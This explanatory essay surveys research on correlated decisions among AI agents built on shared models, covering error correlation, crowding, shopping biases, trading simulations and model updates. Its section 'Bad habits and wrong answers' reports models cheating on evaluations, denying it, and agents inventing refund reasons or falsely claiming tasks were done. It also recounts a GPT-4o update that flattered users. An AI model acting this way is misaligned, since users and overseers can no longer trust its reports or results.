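In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people, independent failures would mean that both fail 1% of people. If both actually fail 3%, the score is 3.

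Systems trained on exactly the same data generally had more similar failures than systems trained on separate samples from the same source. Results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. In tests on photographs of celebrities, these systems had less similar failures than systems trained from scratch, contrary to the prediction. In language tests, the most similar failures came from systems that kept all the foundation model's weights unchanged and added only a simple classifier. But a method that kept 99.92% of the weights unchanged produced about as much similarity as one that adjusted all of them, so the number of shared weights did not reliably predict how similar the failures were.

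Those experiments used small classification tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied language models on a much larger scale, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
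|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

These results are about 0.40 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They aren't estimates of ρ, because they leave out how often two models fail on the same question.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement between two models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Ross and colleagues found the same tendency in their simulated market. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

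They also simulated hiring, with 20 models scoring real résumés and each firm interviewing its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% would have got none. If all the firms had used one model and one job description, the figure would have been 75%, because every firm would have picked the same quarter. Some of the 20% may simply have been poor candidates. Still, the different models' rankings agreed far more than unrelated rankings would, though far less than those from copies of one model. Restricting firms to models from one company made fairly little difference, which suggests that how alike the decisions are depends more on how many people use one model version than on how many use one provider.

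### How much agreement is too much

All these results depend on a baseline, the amount of agreement expected from unrelated systems. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that no baseline is neutral and that a reasonable change of baseline can make the excess agreement almost disappear.

If two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and their errors are independent, we would expect both to be right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both to be wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), for a total agreement of 68%. If the observed agreement is 80%, the models seem to agree 12 percentage points more often than this simple baseline.

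But suppose that 60 of the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while the other 40 are hard and each model independently has an even chance of getting each one right. The models agree on all 60 easy questions and about 20 of the hard ones, or about 80 in total. Question difficulty then explains all the extra agreement. The amount of extra agreement also depends on which questions are on the test. With only the 40 hard questions, each model would score 50%, the simple baseline would be 50% agreement, and the models would show no excess under either baseline.

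Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a baseline that accounts for difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This doesn't show that the models are independent, because researchers usually judge a question's difficulty by how many models get it wrong. If all the models learned the same false fact, the question about it would look hard, and a baseline that adjusts for difficulty would hide the shared error the researchers were looking for. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation. It appeared as they added other companies' models, because the comparison revealed that some questions were hard for OpenAI's models in particular. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can make any set of results look independent. They advise researchers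 to justify their baseline in advance, try several, and investigate if the conclusions differ. They concluded that some real monoculture remained in the Hugging Face data, because models clustered by developer.

The reason the models fail together matters less on the day of a failure than afterwards, when people have to choose a remedy. In the example with 40 hard questions, both models fail on 10 questions out of 100 instead of the 4 that the simple baseline predicts. A bank that has to deal with the failures gets all 10, whatever caused them. But if the tasks are hard for every model, moving half the users to another provider won't help.

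The baseline also matters for a forecasting study that found a much higher number. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro calls the models "a single oracle with noise" and compares their correlation with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

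That conclusion is too strong, because two forecasters who face the same surprise err in the same direction even if they have nothing in common. If two people with no skill independently guess probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, for events that happen half the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.86, because the same outcome enters both. The human range comes from other research, so it doesn't show what people would have scored on these 568 questions.

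A more convincing result in the study is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would still give a number that was too high. Spiro found no sign that Metaculus forecasters had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT's launch, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated. Those forecasters are also unusually skilled and decide for themselves how to use a model's answer, while a personal agent's user may see only the result, such as a completed booking.

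### One request to many copies

Copies of one model can give different answers to the same request because the software picks each word at random, according to probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words.

This randomness protects a large population less than one might expect. Suppose the model books the 7 a.m. flight 70% of the time and the 9 a.m. flight otherwise. Two agents will choose different flights 42% of the time, so their users may think the agents have different preferences. But out of 10,000 agents, about 7,000 will choose the 7 a.m. flight, give or take a hundred. The airline will get almost the same rush every time, even though the correlation between the agents' choices is zero because each draw is independent. The correlation becomes positive only if something changes the 70% for all the agents at once, such as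 a new model version.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers to the same request are. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and used software to score the similarity of each pair of answers, with 1 as the maximum. Although the settings allowed plenty of randomness, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

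Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to the comparison with unrelated requests because two answers about time will share many words even if their ideas differ. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remained. They leave open whether the effect is real, since nobody had collected human answers to the same requests.

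They also sorted answers by content, which is closer to what matters for an agent's choices. When 15 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Of the 12 topics they tried, time drew some of the least varied answers. Changing the wording of the request made the answers more varied, so the models could produce less common ideas but seldom did by default.

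Product recommendations look much more varied when whole lists are compared. The market-research firm SparkToro and the start-up Gumshoe.ai had 600 volunteers run the same 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI, for a total of nearly 3,000 runs, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that ChatGPT and Google returned the same brands in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. How often a brand appeared across many answers was more consistent than its position in the list.

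Comparing whole lists of brands is a misleading way to measure how alike agents' decisions are when each agent buys one item. If every answer named the same three leading brands and four others drawn at random from 20, two answers would contain the same seven brands only about once in 4,800 tries, but all the agents could still buy from the same leading brand.

### Copies that serve different users

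*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of personal agents. It compares a generic agent, which knew nothing about the user, with a personalised one. The generic agent shows what copies do with nearly the same input, so the difference between the two roughly measures the effect of personal data.

In Matz and colleagues' first study, GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages for 1,000 American users, who already followed both pages in each pair. The personalised agent, unlike the generic one, received the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a 20-line profile drawn from status updates. For comparison, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random. Both agents chose pages that were, on average, more popular than the random picks. Both shifts were small, but the generic agent's (0.21 standard deviations) was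 over two and a half times as large as the personalised agent's (0.08).

In the second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150, and then agents based on GPT-5-mini chose for them. The generic agent gave everyone the most popular items, and its choices were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own. A short profile was enough to stop this, and the personalised agent's choices were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than people's own.

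Personalisation also narrowed the range of things each person got. People with rare tastes were generally no more likely than others to get rare choices from their agents, unless the agent had seen their earlier choices of the same kind, such as the films they had picked.

These results are encouraging about systemic risk, but Matz and colleagues measured how popular the chosen items were, which is only a proxy for how often two users' agents choose the same one. Two agents could both avoid famous films and still choose the same obscure one. The losses were also greater when an agent chose items one at a time or relied on past choices of the same kind, and a personal agent that books trips will often do both.

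*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker influence from users among agents in real use. The agents ran on OpenClaw and posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in its first week. Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 agents with their owners and compared each agent's posts with its owner's on Twitter on 43 features, including topics, values, mood and style. On 37 of them, agents resembled their own owners more than chance would explain, even when the owners had not written a public description for the agent. But the typical correlation was only about 0.07, and the highest was 0.17.

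The low numbers partly reflect thin data, since Luo and colleagues had at most ten tweets per owner. They cite earlier research in which one person's style on two platforms correlated at only 0.10 to 0.15. As a group, the agents were also more positive than their owners. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average mood of their posts was 0.45, against 0.13 for the owners' tweets. The study shows that users leave traces in their agents' behaviour, but it can't show how alike two agents on the same model are, because OpenClaw users choose their own models and Luo and colleagues did not hold the model fixed.

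Two other results suggest that copies of a model can make different decisions when they have different information. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites simulations in which models given different occupations and incomes in their instructions spent money like a realistic mix of households. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment in which language models took the place of finance professionals, each with a private clue about what to buy. The models followed their own clue 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, and so were less likely to follow the crowd. Models instructed to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. A provider that tuned its agents to get users the best deal might therefore make the agents' decisions less independent.

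None of these studies measures what matters most here, which is how often agents make the same choice when each has its own user's memory and accounts. Researchers could test this by giving the same errand to the agents of a thousand consenting users, each with its real memory and accounts, and counting how many choose the same option. The users' own choices would provide the baseline, since people also often choose the same thing, such as a morning flight. Repeating the test with a new model version would show how many decisions shift in the same direction at once. A provider could do much of this with its own logs, but outside researchers don't have the data.

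### What pulls agents apart and what holds them together

Memory is probably the main source of useful difference between agents' decisions. An agent with a record that its user hates early starts will skip the 7 a.m. flight, while one with a record of its user's noon wedding will book it. New users' agents have little in memory, so a popular product's agents may be most alike just after launch and become less alike over the following year. Memory helps only if it contains something relevant to the decision, and an agent may have stored every restaurant its user likes but nothing about which insurance they would buy.

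The user's instructions work the same way but cover only what the user thought to mention. Everything else depends on the model's weights and the provider's standing instructions. If three-quarters of passengers say nothing about stopovers, their agents will all apply the same default, such as a preference for direct flights.

Shared sources can lead different agents to similar decisions, even when the agents run on different models. If all the agents use one flight-search connector and usually choose from its top results, a change in how the connector sorts flights will shift their choices in the same direction. A wrong price or a false report of a strike will have the same effect.

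The similarity of copies also weakens the common safeguard of having a second agent check the first one's work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for when agents on similar models fail on the same inputs. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that a shared failure can look exactly like successful confirmation.

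Suppose one agent checks another's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a ticket is refundable, and each agent is wrong 10% of the time. When they agree, the chance that both are wrong is about 1% if their errors are independent, 6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if they always make the same errors. In the last case, the check raises confidence without making the answer more likely to be right.

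### When an update changes every agent

A model update can change millions of decisions even if no user's data changes. It is therefore a common shock to behaviour, just as a database failure is a common shock to service.

The best-known case came before personal agents were widely available. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The new version had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had thought its manner was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

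The trial failed because it measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A staged release would catch a crash, but it can miss a fault in the model's behaviour if that fault also improves the provider's measures of success.

Behaviour can also change without any change to the model's weights. In July 2025, the Grok account on X posted antisemitic messages after its developer, xAI, changed some of the code around the model. xAI said the change was live for 16 hours and the underlying model wasn't the cause, so a record of model versions would have shown nothing unusual.

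Those faults were easy to see because the models wrote strange things in public. A shift in an agent's purchases could be much harder to notice. If agents add travel insurance to 5% of bookings and an update raises that to 9%, ten million bookings will include 400,000 extra policies. Each purchase would look reasonable to the user who approved it. The insurer would see the jump at once. The provider could find it by comparing logs from before and after the update, but it might not think to do so.

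*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* lists the risks of updating many agents simultaneously among the field's open questions. Nobody has published a comparison of a personal agent's decisions in real use before and after an update. Updates don't always make agents more alike, since one that helped agents use memory better could make their choices more varied. Providers also use quick updates to correct bad ones.

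### Bad habits and wrong answers

Some faults are present in every copy of a model from the start. One is a tendency to cheat, which means appearing to complete a task by breaking its rules or exploiting a loophole. For example, a personal agent might invent a reason for a refund, or report that it had cancelled a subscription when it had only sent an email. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. The news site CyberScoop reported that more capable models were no more likely to cheat and that the researchers blamed training techniques. If they are right, the tendency is in the model's weights, so every agent running on that model has it.

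Asking the agent whether it followed the rules is a weak check. According to CyberScoop, the models did not acknowledge that they were cheating, and fewer than half said the cheating was wrong when a user challenged them.

If a model's tendency to cheat comes from its training, two models from one company could cheat at very different rates. A provider that switched users between them to save money or get through an outage could change how honestly millions of agents behave without their users' consent.

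Such differences would also complicate the case for more providers, because for a habit like cheating, the quality of the most popular model can matter more than the number of models. Suppose one provider's model cheats on 1% of tasks and three other providers' models each cheat on 5%. If users split equally among the four, their agents would cheat on 4% of tasks, compared with 1% if everyone used the first model.

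However, an average rate may not show how alike the copies are. A rate of 4% could mean that a model cheats occasionally on every kind of task, or that it cheats nearly always on one kind in 25 and hardly ever on the rest. In the second case, almost every agent given that kind of task would cheat, while users with other tasks would rarely see anything wrong. AISI's tests may also tempt models to cheat more than ordinary errands do, so its findings don't predict how often personal agents would cheat.

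Agents on one model can give many people the same wrong information. If people ask for the deadline to register to vote, an out-of-date answer is likely to repeat, because the copies learned from the same old pages or find the same ones when they search. People who misremember a deadline err in both directions, so some of them still turn up early. But if agents give everyone in a county last year's deadline, and this year's is a week earlier, everyone who waits until that date will miss it. The provider can correct the answer for later users, but it would have to search its logs to find and warn people whose agents had already put the wrong date in their calendars.

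## What happens when many agents choose alike

Similar decisions can hurt people even when every agent has its facts right and does what its user asked. Suppose a clinic opens ten appointment slots with 100 places each, and 1,000 personal agents ask for a place at the same moment. If they all pick the same slot because it looks best, 100 succeed and 900 fail, although the clinic has room for everyone. If each picks a slot at random, about 960 succeed, and the other 40 or so fail because some slots get slightly more than 100 requests.

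The 900 agents that failed can try again. If they all request the next-best slot each time, the last users get a place in the tenth round, by which time the clinic's website has handled 5,500 requests instead of about 1,040. If the clinic accepts only one request per patient, 900 places stay empty.

Fewer agents succeed as more of them pick the best slot. If a share h picks it and the rest spread evenly over all ten, about 1,000 − 900h succeed, or 730 when h is 30%.

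The agents fail here because they choose at the same time. If they arrived one after another at a website that showed live availability, each would see which slots were full and get a place on the first try. But personal agents are more likely than people to arrive together, because a cancellation email can reach thousands of them within seconds and they work even at night.

### When a better ranking leaves both employers worse off

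Crowding can also leave people with worse results. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate. Each employer can rank the candidates independently or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for everyone who uses it.

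Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. The pool has one outstanding candidate, and everyone else is adequate. An employer's own interviews rank the outstanding candidate first half the time, and the shared ranking does so 70% of the time. Any ranking that doesn't put this candidate first puts them far down the list. The table shows an employer's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

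| | Rival uses own interviews | Rival uses shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses own interviews | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Employer uses shared ranking | 52.5% | 35% |

An employer does better with the shared ranking whatever its rival does, so both use it, and each has a 35% chance. Each would have had a 37.5% chance if both had relied on their own interviews. Interviews are less accurate than the ranking, but if one employer overlooks the candidate, the other may not, whereas both overlook the candidate if the shared ranking is wrong about them.

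With these numbers, the trap exists only if the shared ranking's accuracy is between about 67% and 75%. Below that range, an employer whose rival uses the shared ranking does better with interviews. Above it, both employers do better when both use the ranking than when both interview.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a trap of this kind exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold:

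- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either one is better, on average, than the second candidate in the same ranking. The employer who chooses second then gains from a fresh opinion.
- The employer who chooses second gets a better candidate, on average, if the rival who chose first used a less accurate ranking.

Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They don't always hold under other models of error. In Plackett-Luce, another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference to the second employer when the alternative is equally accurate. In a simulation with 15 candidates and a different pattern of errors, sharing was better.

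The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one with three candidates, the shared algorithm lowered the quality of the people hired by about 4%. In another with three employers, it lowered each employer's average result from 0.552 to 0.551. They also constructed cases where sharing turns a gain into a loss, but the theorem shows only that harm is possible, not that it is usually large.

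Renters could face the same problem. If one model ranks flats for most renters in a city and undervalues a good flat, that flat may stay empty while their agents compete for the others. A renter who switched to a less accurate agent would probably do worse, so individual renters have little reason to fix the problem. The theorem is about employers, so applying it to personal agents is an inference.

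### Whether agents can stay out of each other's way

Agents that expect many others to make the same choice could try to choose differently. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* with 16 language models and a group of people. They asked an open question, such as to name a city, and rewarded pairs either for giving the same answer or for giving different ones.

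| Reward for | Copies of one model that agreed | People who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer | 72% | 31% |
| Different answers | 27% | 4% |

Copies that were trying to differ agreed more than 25% of the time, as if they were choosing at random from fewer than four equally likely answers. For people, the equivalent is about 25 answers. The models' written reasoning often included a sensible strategy, such as choosing something obscure, but copies that reason alike can settle on the same obscure answer.

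If one slot was popular and the other nine equally unpopular, two of the clinic's 1,000 agents would pick the same slot 27% of the time when about 49% of all the agents picked the popular one. Roughly 610 agents would then get a place. This is only an illustration, because the 27% is an average over many questions and models.

Copies of a model agreed less when Ballestero and colleagues gave them different personas, raised the temperature, or told them to write a long list of answers and pick one at random. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference. The persona result is encouraging for personal agents, which know something about their users, but people were still better at giving different answers than the models were, even when the models ran at extreme temperatures.

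A repeated game gives agents a chance to learn from failure. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 agents choose between two sides in each round. Agents on the less crowded side gained a point and the others lost one. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the winning sides and its own choices and results for the last three rounds.

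| Agents on the stronger model | Their average score per round minus that of the others |
|---|---|
| 1 of 11 | +0.11 |
| 2 of 11 | −0.02 |
| 3 of 11 | −0.04 |
| 6 of 11 | −0.33 |

The better model therefore helped, if at all, only when few other agents had it. When all 11 agents used it, they lost an average of 0.40 points a round, whereas they would have lost about 0.25 by tossing coins.

Chong and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple model. The weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and the stronger agents pick the opposite side with probability q. If f is the stronger agents' share of the population, the two pulls balance when

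f = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Above that share, the stronger agents themselves form the crowd they were trying to avoid. The estimates ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737 give a balance point of 14%, close to the measured 13%.

The stronger agents could keep an advantage by sometimes tossing a coin instead of following their judgement, but they would have to do so more often as their share of the group rose. If they made up six of 11 agents, the formula implies that they would have to toss a coin about 86% of the time, which would remove almost all the benefit of the better model. In the experiment, giving every agent a private random number didn't restore the advantage, and few choices followed the number.

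This pilot used one pair of models and ran each setup one to three times. Even the +0.11 may be chance, because its standard error was 0.13. The loss with six agents is better supported, and it doesn't require the stronger model to predict the crowd well, because six out of 11 agents that follow any shared rule will usually be the majority.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, also found that language-model agents sharing a limited resource coordinated no better than people or simple baselines, though their groups had only three or four agents. People coordinate fairly well in a related game, where they decide whether to enter a market with limited room. In experiments cited in *The Coordination Gap* (2026), the number of entrants settles near the market's capacity, even though individual choices remain hard to predict.

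All these games leave out prices and live availability, which spread demand in real markets. The games are most relevant when agents must commit before seeing what others have done.

### What shopping agents buy

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to see how agents choose between products. Each page showed two rows of four items taken from real Amazon listings. The researchers shuffled the items and, in some experiments, also varied their prices, ratings and labels. They told the agent to choose something suitable for a typical person.

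An item's position on the page strongly affected how often the agents bought it, and the effect differed by model. All three main models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Claude bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't remove the effect.

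Biases toward products in particular positions partly cancel out among human shoppers or across several models, because different buyers favour different positions. If most buyers' agents ran on one model, the product in the position that model tends to choose would gain sales from all of them.

Purchases were also concentrated. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models. In some categories, the agents never bought certain brands. A product that one model ranks a close second might still sell well to people with varied tastes, but sell almost nothing to that model's agents.

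Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version during the study, so the researchers repeated some of the tests with the same products. One Fitbit watch lost 25.1 percentage points of market share, and a Kenmore washing machine lost 25.6. The top choices of desk lamp and toilet paper also changed. If agents on that model had bought a million watches under each version, the Fitbit would have lost about 250,000 sales without any change in price or quality.

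Behaviour changed less when the model's name stayed the same. Allouah and colleagues repeated their tests after about seven weeks and found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but Gemini's preference for the top row had grown.

Sellers can tailor their listings to the model that is choosing. In one test, an AI system rewrote a desk pad's title for GPT-4.1, and the product's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points. The same title raised its share by about 5 points with Claude and 2 with Gemini, though the Gemini gain could have been chance. In a market with one dominant model, a seller would need to find only one successful title. However, rewriting titles had a significant effect in only a quarter of cases.

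Similar agents could also make demand change more abruptly. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* treats market demand as the sum of what each agent is willing to pay. Suppose 1,000 people want a hotel room, and their maximum prices are spread evenly between £80 and £120. If the hotel raises its price from £99 to £101, the number of buyers falls from 525 to 475. If their agents all apply the same default limit of £100, the number falls from 1,000 to zero.

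The shop experiments probably exaggerate how alike real personal agents would be, because the agents in them knew nothing about their users. In the study by Matz and colleagues, even a short profile made agents' choices less uniform. Simple instructions also had a large effect in the shop experiments. When the researchers told the agents to prioritise price, a 10% price cut raised the odds of a purchase by 81% to 165%, depending on the model.

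The models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Consumers have adopted agents faster than researchers have tested them. Meta's Muse agent was at the top of Apple's App Store by 22 September 2026, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. A retail analyst in that article said people would hand over tasks such as comparing deals across sites.

### Traders with good information and bad

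Financial markets are a useful test of similar decisions because researchers can compare an asset's price with its true value, at least in a simulation. Ross and colleagues first gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in price, trend and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value, then measured how closely the remaining parts moved together across models.

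More capable pairs of models were more alike. Capability scores explained between 48% and 58% of the variation in similarity across the 21 pairs, depending on the capability test. Having the same provider did not significantly predict similarity. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers would not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs aren't independent observations. The study lists two models from each of four companies, so only three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider. With so few, a real effect could easily go undetected.

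The comparison is also weak evidence about what happens when millions of people use one provider's model. Two models from the same company, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, can differ in size and training, while two personal agents on the same version of Claude Sonnet have identical weights. Sharing a model could therefore make a difference even if sharing a provider made none.

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language-model traders shared the market with "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. As the models' share of the market rose, the price stayed closer to the true value. In a market with no noise traders, the average error was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet. Gemini's error was smallest because it traded most aggressively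 when the price was wrong.

Similar decisions were an advantage here because the agents were right. The simulation made it much easier for them to be right by giving each one a nearly accurate estimate of the true value.

The result reversed when the agents shared bad information. In every round, all of them received eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. The average error in a market of only language models was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders. Sonnet's trades moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

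Each version of the market had only three to five runs, and each run used one model. The false comments misled Haiku, Sonnet and Gemini, so mixing the three in one run would probably have helped little.

AI models don't always trade alike. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* describes a contest in which six models traded under identical conditions. Gemini made 238 trades and Claude only 38, and the results ranged from a healthy profit to ChatGPT's 63% loss. The models clearly behaved differently, though one contest can't show much about their skill.

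Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, are more optimistic about AI traders. In their experiment, mentioned in the previous section, models abandoned their own clues because of earlier trades in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for finance professionals. When the models did so, they traded against the crowd.

Those results are about imitation, but agents can also act alike without copying each other, as when a million of them read the same headline and sell. Hansen and Lee recognise this difference and leave the effects of widespread use of one model to other research. They also found that the models made very few rational decisions when a red signal meant good news and a green one meant bad news. A shared quirk like this could matter when many agents react to the same information.

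### Evidence from ChatGPT outages

ChatGPT outages during trading hours offer indirect evidence from real markets. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines 21 such outages in 2023 and 2024. For each American stock in the sample, it compares five-minute periods during an outage with the same times of day on the previous five trading days.

Trading by ordinary investors fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages, which suggests some of them were using it to trade. Signs of disagreement between investors increased, and stocks moved together less. The main pattern shared across stocks explained 11.4% of the variation in their movements during outages, compared with 17.0% at other times. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5%, and company-specific volatility fell by 12.1%.

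One would expect this if ChatGPT gives many investors similar ideas, since shared mistakes don't cancel out across a market. He also found that the effects of synchronised selling tended to reverse within days, a sign of overreaction, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

A 27.5% fall in market-wide volatility seems large for a 5.6% fall in one group's trading, and 21 outages is a small sample. The fall in trading persisted when He excluded days with major economic news, but the data didn't show what investors asked ChatGPT or which accounts used it. These investors also read an answer and then decided for themselves. Agents that placed the trades could have a stronger effect because no one would reconsider the advice, or a weaker one if they had more information about their users.

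Another study based on the same kind of outages presents ChatGPT's effect on prices as mostly beneficial, according to Singapore Management University. Both interpretations can be partly right, because a tool that helps investors understand company news can make prices more accurate on most days and still lead many of them into the same mistake on others.

### Bank withdrawals, tickets and appeals

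The same mechanism could affect other parts of life, but the evidence gets thinner the further it is from financial trading.

| Setting | What researchers have observed | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Investors act less alike when ChatGPT is down | Personal agents would have the same effect or a stronger one |
| Bank withdrawals | Models trade on shared news in simulations | Agents could start or speed up a run |
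| Tickets and appointments | Agents crowd together in small laboratory games | Agents would overload real sales |
| Appeals filed in bulk | Nothing directly comparable in these studies | The whole effect |

Suppose a bank has enough cash to pay out 10% of its deposits at once, and half its depositors let agents move their savings. A rumour then leads a quarter of the agents on one model to withdraw everything. If all the agents run on that model, the bank loses 12.5% of its deposits, more than it can pay. If the agents are split equally among four models and only one model's agents react, it loses about 3%. The split provides no protection if the agents on all four models react the same way.

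Such withdrawals aren't always harmful. Hansen and Lee point out that leaving an insolvent bank is rational and may impose useful discipline on banks. A run on a sound bank is worse because it can force the bank to sell assets at a loss. An agent might still be right to withdraw early if it expected others to do so, and copies of one model have good reason to expect that of each other.

Deposit insurance gives most small savers little reason to join a bank run. Requiring users to approve transfers also slows agents down, unless an urgent message persuades thousands of users to approve one within the same few minutes. Even without a rumour, agents might cause a slower problem if millions of them moved savings whenever another bank offered a slightly better interest rate.

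*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists correlated behaviour by agents among the new risks to the financial system. It also describes correlated behaviour by people as always intentional, which is an overstatement. Drivers, for example, fill a motorway at 8 a.m. without planning to do it together. Agents would probably make an old problem larger and quicker to develop rather than create a new one.

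Ticket sales are closer to the clinic example, except that crowding doesn't reduce the number of people served. If 500,000 agents all try to buy 50,000 concert tickets at ten o'clock, 50,000 people still get in. Crowding affects who gets the tickets and how much traffic the site must handle. More is lost when places go unused, such as when appointments pass before anyone can rebook them.

Appeals might become a problem just because agents make them easy to file. Suppose a city issues 20,000 parking fines a month, drivers appeal 1,000 of them (5%), and staff can handle 1,500 appeals. If agents raise the rate to 30%, the city gets 6,000 appeals a month, and its backlog grows by three months of work every month. The rise could be sudden if a model update made all the agents better at spotting a possible defence.

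Some of these appeals would be justified, and drivers who had been too busy to appeal would get their money back. Similar appeals are also easier to handle in bulk, because one decision about a badly placed sign could settle a thousand cases. The city could use AI too, though that might start a contest. In an appendix on medical billing, Ross and colleagues conjecture, without data, that hospitals' agents might learn to claim more while insurers' agents learn to refuse more.

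### When agreement helps

Many tasks have a correct answer, and people benefit when every agent finds it. If a bridge closes, all the agents should stop sending drivers over it, even though this causes some crowding on the next bridge. Similar agents are also good at making matching choices without communicating. If the 72% agreement in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment carried over, two friends who had to pick the same restaurant without contacting each other would do better by leaving the choice to agents running copies of one model than by guessing for themselves.

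A provider could also assign agents to slots, which independent users can't do. If the clinic's 1,000 agents all used one provider, it could send 100 to each of the ten slots, and all of them would succeed, compared with 960 under random choice. This doesn't require a monopoly. Four providers with 250 agents each would get the same result, even with no contact between them, if each spread its agents evenly over the slots.

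Assignment helps more when users have different needs. Suppose 100 of the patients can come only at 9 a.m. and the other 900 pick slots at random. About 190 agents then ask for the 100 places at 9 a.m., and about 47 of the patients who need that time don't get one. A provider that knew everyone's calendar could give those places to the 100 patients who need them and assign everyone else to other slots.

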